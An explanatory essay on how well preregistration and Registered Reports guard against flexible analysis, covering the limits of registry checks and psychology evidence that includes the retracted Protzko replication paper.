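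New questions and the next-model protocol, both described earlier, make it harder for researchers to run a test before registering it. But no record can show that they hadn't already tested an existing open model on the registered questions, so readers who rely on the documents alone can't rule this out. Sceptics can at least write 1,100 questions of their own and repeat the test.

The endpoint check depends on the plan being specific. Critics are right that many plans are too vague to violate, and such plans can pass every comparison in the table. Readers can test a plan by trying to describe a result that would have counted against the hypothesis. If they can't, the study is exploratory, whatever its label. Reviewers of a Registered Report can demand a more specific plan before the data exist, but ordinary registries don't require anyone to do so.

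Even a specific plan can be impossible to fail. Pinto searched the project's code for every outcome named in 299 registered decision rules. For two rules from a completed study, no code could produce any of the registered outcomes, so neither a success nor a failure could have appeared. Pinto discloses writing the missing code only after seeing the data. An earlier version of the search was so lenient that it found no problems. Readers can do a small version of this check by looking in the published code for the line that would print "not supported".

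Unreported arms are the hardest item to check, because readers can't count registrations they can't see. Lam-Muir releases the registrations behind the reported claims. It keeps the others sealed until their experiments run or are formally retired. Sealing protects future tests, but readers can't tell how many experiments are waiting or whether one has been quietly abandoned. Publishing a numbered list of the sealed plans, with a hash and a status for each, would let readers count them without revealing their contents.

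### Evidence that the commitments work

The best-known evidence comes from psychology. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that the results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of 71 Registered Reports and 96% of 152 ordinary papers.

Some arithmetic shows that the figure for ordinary papers is implausible even without the comparison. If π is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, *P* the average power and α the significance threshold, then with no selection or flexible analysis

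$$\text{share of positive results} = \pi P + (1-\pi)\alpha$$

Power is higher than α, so this share can't exceed *P*. A share of 96% would require average power of at least 96% even if every hypothesis were true, and few fields achieve that. Selective publication or flexible analysis must therefore explain a good part of the 96%. By contrast, one would expect a share of 44% with 90% power if about 46% of the hypotheses were true.

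This doesn't show that Registered Reports caused the whole difference. Many of them were replications, and researchers may prefer the format for hypotheses they doubt. The journal's promise to publish a null could also explain much of the gap by itself, because null results that would otherwise have gone unpublished get published.

Posting a plan on a registry seems to bring fewer benefits than a Registered Report, in which a journal agrees to publish a study before its results are known. *Preregistration in Practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results or smaller effects, but they had larger samples and more often included a power calculation. The comparison is observational, and careful researchers may be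 more likely both to preregister and to plan a large sample.

Researchers may often depart from their preregistered plans. A review of 92 preregistered neuroscience studies found that only 15 fully adhered to them. But full adherence is a poor measure of quality, because a trivial change in software counts the same as a new primary outcome, and detailed plans offer more opportunities to deviate than vague ones. It matters more whether researchers disclosed the departures and whether the paper still reports the registered result.

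Supporters of preregistration have also broken its rules. *High Replicability of Newly Discovered Social-Behavioural Findings Is Achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) reported that new findings replicated well when four laboratories used large samples, preregistration and open methods. The journal retracted the paper in 2024. The individual experiments were preregistered, but the analysis across experiments that supported the title was not, although the paper said it was. The retraction notice also cited concerns that the researchers had chosen outcome measures with knowledge of the data. The researchers accepted that their statements about preregistration were incorrect but disputed the other concerns.

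Even without these problems, the study couldn't have shown that preregistration improves replication, because it had no comparison group of laboratories working in the usual way. The retraction does show how a public plan is useful, because critics compared the paper with the project's own records and found that the analysis in the title wasn't in them.
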